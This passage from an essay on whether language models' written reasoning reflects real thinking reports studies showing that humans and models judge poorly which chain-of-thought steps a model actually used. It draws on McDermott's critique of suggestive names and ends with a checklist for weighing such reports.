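Imitation is a more serious rival explanation than the full table because language models that learn from people's writing exist. Their training text is full of people giving reasons, hesitating and catching their own mistakes, so a model can learn to produce these signs of thought whether or not it thinks. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a reasoning model only needs enough examples of what the steps look like to mimic them on the way to a plausible result, without learning a general procedure. His working hypothesis is that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching.

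Learned imitation is the main reason for estimating that a model that doesn't think would still give a fluent explanation with a probability as high as 0.90. But unlike the lookup table, which might refute a definition of thinking, learned imitation doesn't refute one, because a system can imitate and think at the same time, as people do when they use an arithmetic method they were taught.

The harder problem is to find out whether a model has copied only the wording of explanations or also the way of working that they describe. If it has copied only the wording, it should do worse on questions unlike those in its training text, and changing a number in its steps shouldn't reliably change its answer to match. The tests therefore have a much higher ratio than the explanation alone. But if the exchange about 1/4 and 79/401 gets into the text used to train next year's models, one of them could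 answer from memory, and an examiner would need a new question.

### How readers judge the steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, checked whether readers can see from the text how a model reached its answer, which would make the tests unnecessary. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed sentence.

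They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A more obvious choice was an earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but removing that sentence made no real difference, presumably because the figure was still in the question.

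Across 50 such questions, people were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. A scientific or technical background didn't help, nor did spending longer on a question. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

The participants may have been better at judging which sentence gives a reason for another. The sentence about 60 metres does give a reason for the later one, and they may have picked it for that, although the instructions asked what would change if a sentence were missing. The problems were also easy enough for the models to solve without depending much on any one sentence. Even so, the participants couldn't tell from reading which sentences the model had used, and their agreement with one another was a poor guide to whether they were right.

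Language models are poor judges of this too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, from September 2026, measures a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the answer it finally gave. The researchers estimated that chance by having the model continue 50 times from each point in the chain. In one geometry solution, two steps both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest the model has made a mistake. One left the chance unchanged, while the other led the model to a sign error in a point's position and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

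When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the best one without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped, but mostly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. On chains that ended in a right answer, where one would hope to find a real insight, the trained models reached only 10% to 20% of the possible score. However, the measure gives a step zero if the model that wrote the chain was going to reach the same answer anyway, even if the answer logically requires that step.

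Names can also mislead readers. *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) criticizes researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the names. McDermott suggested calling the part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood something. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, repeats his example of a program that records that happiness is a state of mind. If a programmer renames "STATE-OF-MIND" as "G1073", the program works as before, but a reader now learns only that happiness is a G1073.

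Editing a chain of thought takes more care than editing a label in a program, because removing "Wait" or "I see" while the model is still writing might change its answer. It is safer to let the model finish, then remove such phrases from the copy that a human judge reads.

### A checklist

1. Decide what would count as thinking, and write down the odds before reading the report.
2. Find out what produced the report. If you know the code and it fixes the words, use a ratio of 1 and judge the program by its code.
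3. Reread the report without its suggestive names and exclamations.
4. Estimate how likely the same report would be from a program that had only learned to imitate such reports.
5. Change some of the written steps, or trace the computation, and see whether the results fit the report.
6. Ask why-questions that the program is unlikely to have met before.
7. Multiply the odds by the ratios, without counting similar evidence twice, then repeat the sum for any other standard of thinking that you take seriously.
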